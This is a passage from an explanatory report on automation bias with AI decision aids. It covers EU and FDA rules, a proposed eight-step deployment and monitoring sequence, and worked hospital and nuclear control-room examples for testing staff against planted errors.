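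Article 14 does not limit how often users may accept wrong output, or prescribe an experiment to measure it. A provider might try to meet the automation bias requirement with a warning in the training material, but a warning alone did little to help Bahner's students notice a missed alarm. The European Commission must now ask standards bodies for unified technical standards, which could add a more demanding test.

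### American rules on medical software

Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA authorisation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The FDA issued the current edition on 29 January 2026 to replace one from three weeks earlier, and it is not legally binding. Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt:

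- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

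CAD and programs that interpret heart traces fail the first criterion and remain devices. Drug-interaction and allergy warnings can be exempt.

Over-reliance is relevant mainly to the fourth criterion, which the FDA interprets partly in light of the risk of automation bias. It recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and any missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. For example, software that predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours remains a device, but the FDA intends to be lenient with software that estimates longer-term risk.

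Urgency does not clearly increase automation bias, although the FDA states that it does and cites a 2004 conference paper. A countdown did not make the pathologists in Rosbach's study abandon correct judgements more often, and clinicians have followed wrong advice in online experiments with no patient waiting. Much of the over-reliance would therefore remain if an aid were excluded from urgent decisions.

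Developers have to make independent review possible, but they generally do not have to show that clinicians do it. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Even opening the evidence may not be enough to ensure a proper review, as the students in Manzey's study showed.

The FDA also intends to be lenient with software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But according to the National Law Review, the agency does not explain how it will judge when only one option is appropriate. If a program wrongly treats every alternative as highly improbable, the doctor sees a single wrong diagnosis with no others to compare it with.

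Software that is still regulated as a medical device faces more scrutiny. Makers get most AI devices onto the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. For some image-reading products, this involves testing readers with and without the aid. Readers can do better on average in such a test and still do worse on the cases that the aid gets wrong.

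### A deployment sequence

Hospitals and plants that want to know how their staff will respond to a faulty aid therefore have to find out themselves. The sequence below combines methods from the studies in earlier sections with controls that Stein proposes for regulators. Each step has some support, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Define the error that matters most. Practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors, so a team cannot choose a safeguard until it knows which error it fears more.
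2. Measure how well people perform without the aid. Some errors would happen anyway, as they did among Tsai's residents, and the team should not blame the aid for them.
3. Run the aid silently, on live data but with its output hidden from staff. If an aid performs as poorly as Epic's sepsis model did at Michigan, a hospital should discover this before anyone relies on it.
4. Test users with planted errors of both kinds, false advice and missed problems. People who catch one kind may not catch the other.
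5. Set the order of work. Asking for a first answer before showing the advice has not clearly reduced commission errors, but it should make people search for themselves. It also creates the record needed for the next step.
6. Monitor disagreements and overturned correct answers. A high acceptance rate could mean that the aid is good or that nobody is checking it. Surveys of trust are no substitute, because trust and checking can change separately.
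7. Keep practising without the aid. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skills decline, but regular practice also shows whether the original baseline still holds.
8. Decide in advance when to withdraw the aid. No experiment supports a particular rule, but people who have paid for an aid and got used to it may find reasons to excuse poor results. The break-even formula can help set the limit.

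### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital wants a program that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans, to help emergency doctors who read the scans at night. The most serious error is an omission, where the program flags nothing and the doctor sends home a patient who has a bleed. A false flag is less dangerous, though it may lead to an unnecessary admission.

The hospital measures unaided performance and runs the program silently at the same time. For three months, doctors read 3,000 scans as usual while the program's output stays hidden. Specialists later determine that 150 patients had a bleed:

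| | Program flagged it | Program missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor found it | 131 | 9 | 140 |
| Doctor missed it | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 138 | 12 | 150 |

The program and the doctors are about equally sensitive, at 92% and 93%. The table also shows what the hospital could gain or lose. At best, the program would help doctors find the seven bleeds that it flagged and they missed. At worst, doctors would stop finding the nine that they had found and the program had missed.

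The Nottingham eye-tracking study, in which detection of unmarked cancers fell by a little under half, gives a rough idea of the possible loss. A similar drop here would mean missing about four of the nine bleeds. The hospital would then find at most three more bleeds in three months than before, and fewer if doctors dismissed some correct flags. Because the figure comes from mammography, the hospital could not rely on it and would have to test its own doctors.

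The hospital can use the program's real mistakes for that test. It mixes the 12 bleeds the program missed and some of its false alarms into several hundred ordinary scans, which 24 doctors read over a few weeks. For each scan, a randomly chosen half of the doctors see the program's output. This gives 144 aided and 144 unaided readings of the missed bleeds, which is probably enough to reveal a fall in the doctors' detection rate from 75% to 60%, but not from 75% to 70%.

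In routine use, doctors record a first reading before the program's output appears. If the hospital also lets the program move suspicious scans up the queue, a scan's position will reveal the result before the doctor opens the scan. The hospital would have to decide whether the time saved is worth making the first reading less independent.

Each month, the hospital compares the first readings, final readings and specialists' reports. It counts how often each doctor corrected a mistake after seeing the program's output and how often each abandoned a correct reading. Doctors also work one night a month without the program, and the hospital compares their results with the original 93%.

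Before launch, the hospital decides to switch the program off if, over any six months, doctors change more readings from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Because so few readings change, a bad result could be due to chance, so the hospital would repeat the planted-error test before deciding whether to bring the program back.

### A control-room example

Suppose a plant's managers want an operator support system that diagnoses faults in the feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators. The plant's risk assessment suggests that the worst error would be a commission error, in which the support system wrongly attributes signs of a leak to a faulty level sensor, the crew accept the diagnosis, and the leak grows. The second concern is an omission error, in which the support system does not report a leak.

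The plant has no archive of leaks to test against, so it measures unaided performance in a full-scope simulator during regular training. It records whether each crew identifies the fault, how long they take, and which instruments they consult. The silent run uses live plant data and could last a year or more. It would show how often the system raises false warnings, but it might not include a real leak. Engineers would also have to test the software on simulated faults, including some outside its list, to see whether it reports "unknown" or names the wrong fault.

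Next, 12 crews each face a leak that the system misdiagnoses as a sensor fault, while the panel instruments show the true readings. In another session, each crew faces a leak that the system does not report. For comparison, the crews also face similar leaks without the system. The plant mixes these errors with many correct diagnoses.

If none of the 12 crews follows the wrong diagnosis, the true rate of following it could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Bringing that upper limit below 10% would take 29 crews with no failures, and most plants have fewer crews than that. Plants with similar control rooms could pool their results, which would also spread the cost of simulator time.

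Whether the crew should diagnose a fault before seeing the computer's diagnosis depends on how fast the fault develops. For a slow leak, they can read the relevant instruments and state what they think is wrong first. In a fast disturbance, they follow their procedures, and showing the computer's result at once, as Lee advises, may be more useful than getting an independent view. The plant could also ask the shift technical advisor to form an opinion from the panels alone, so that at least one person has a view the system has not influenced. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with reactor crews.

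Real disagreements between a crew and the system might occur only a few times a year. The plant reviews each one to find out whether the crew or the system was right, and adds new errors to simulator training to see whether crews still catch them. Some sessions start without the system, and in others it fails partway through a fault. The plant agrees beforehand to withdraw the system if a crew acts on a wrong diagnosis during a real event, if a crew's unaided performance falls below the baseline, or if changes to the plant make the training data out of date. The plant can withdraw the system only if it can work without it, which is why Stein's advice to keep the underlying data and manual procedures available matters.

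### Over-reliance in safety review

Nuclear regulators and safety analysts also use AI in their own work. A program might check whether a long safety submission meets each requirement, or summarise the evidence for a reviewer. Stein argues that this carries the same risk of over-reliance as a control-room aid, but that the harm builds up more slowly.

Slow review has some natural protection because reviewers have months to think, several people examine the same submission, and they have to explain their conclusions in writing. Stein worries that these protections could weaken unnoticed. After a program has been right for a year or two, a reviewer may assume there is no problem when it doesn't flag one. Staff who no longer check submissions by hand may lose the ability to do so, and each person may assume that a colleague has checked the output. A written explanation gives little protection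 if the reviewer has copied the program's reasoning.

Stein notes that the NRC's human-factors guidance applies to the companies the agency regulates but not to its own reviews, and he wants the agency to hold itself to the same discipline. Under his proposal, a qualified reviewer would form an initial view on conclusions that matter to safety before seeing the AI's. Managers would track how often reviewers change or reject the AI's findings, and would insert errors to see whether reviewers notice them. He wants independent checks only where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify the cost.

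Stein acknowledges that direct evidence is limited because regulators have only begun to use these tools. Most of his evidence comes from quick decisions. He cites two incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. An analysis attributed the crews' unwarranted trust in the system to training and organisational culture. That supports his point about institutions, but the crews had only moments to decide, while regulators have months. The evidence that people check less after a long run of correct outputs is also mixed. Stein's case is still strong enough to justify planting errors in regulatory reviews, which would cost little and produce the missing evidence.

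### The case for faster adoption

Delaying an aid's introduction can also harm patients. During the silent run in the hospital example, the program flagged seven bleeds that doctors had missed, but no doctor saw those flags. Some of the patients could have come to harm before a specialist corrected the mistake. A hospital can limit this risk by keeping the silent run short, or by having someone outside the test review the flags the same day.

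Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints, including from the chairman of the Senate health committee, that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions the law did not require and held back useful software. The Kenyan trial partly supports the concern that patients lose benefits, since officers there ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. But the trial tested a tool already in use, so it does not show that lighter regulation would have helped patients.

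The nuclear industry's argument for AI is mostly that it saves time. The US Department of Energy used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The NRC hopes for similar savings. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants inspectors to spend less time on administration and reviewers to find information faster, as FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports. She also wants staff to know how to check and challenge an AI's output. The agency is still working out how to assess applicants and plants that use AI.

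A tool that finds documents does not need all eight steps, and requiring them would waste time that engineers could spend on safety. A licence application needs more care. The one-day figure measures how long the document took to produce, not how many errors it contains or how long they take to find. At ten minutes a page, checking 208 pages would take one person about 35 hours, which still leaves a large saving. The saving would be harder to defend if the applicant wrote the document with one language model and the regulator checked it with a similar one, because both models might miss the same error.
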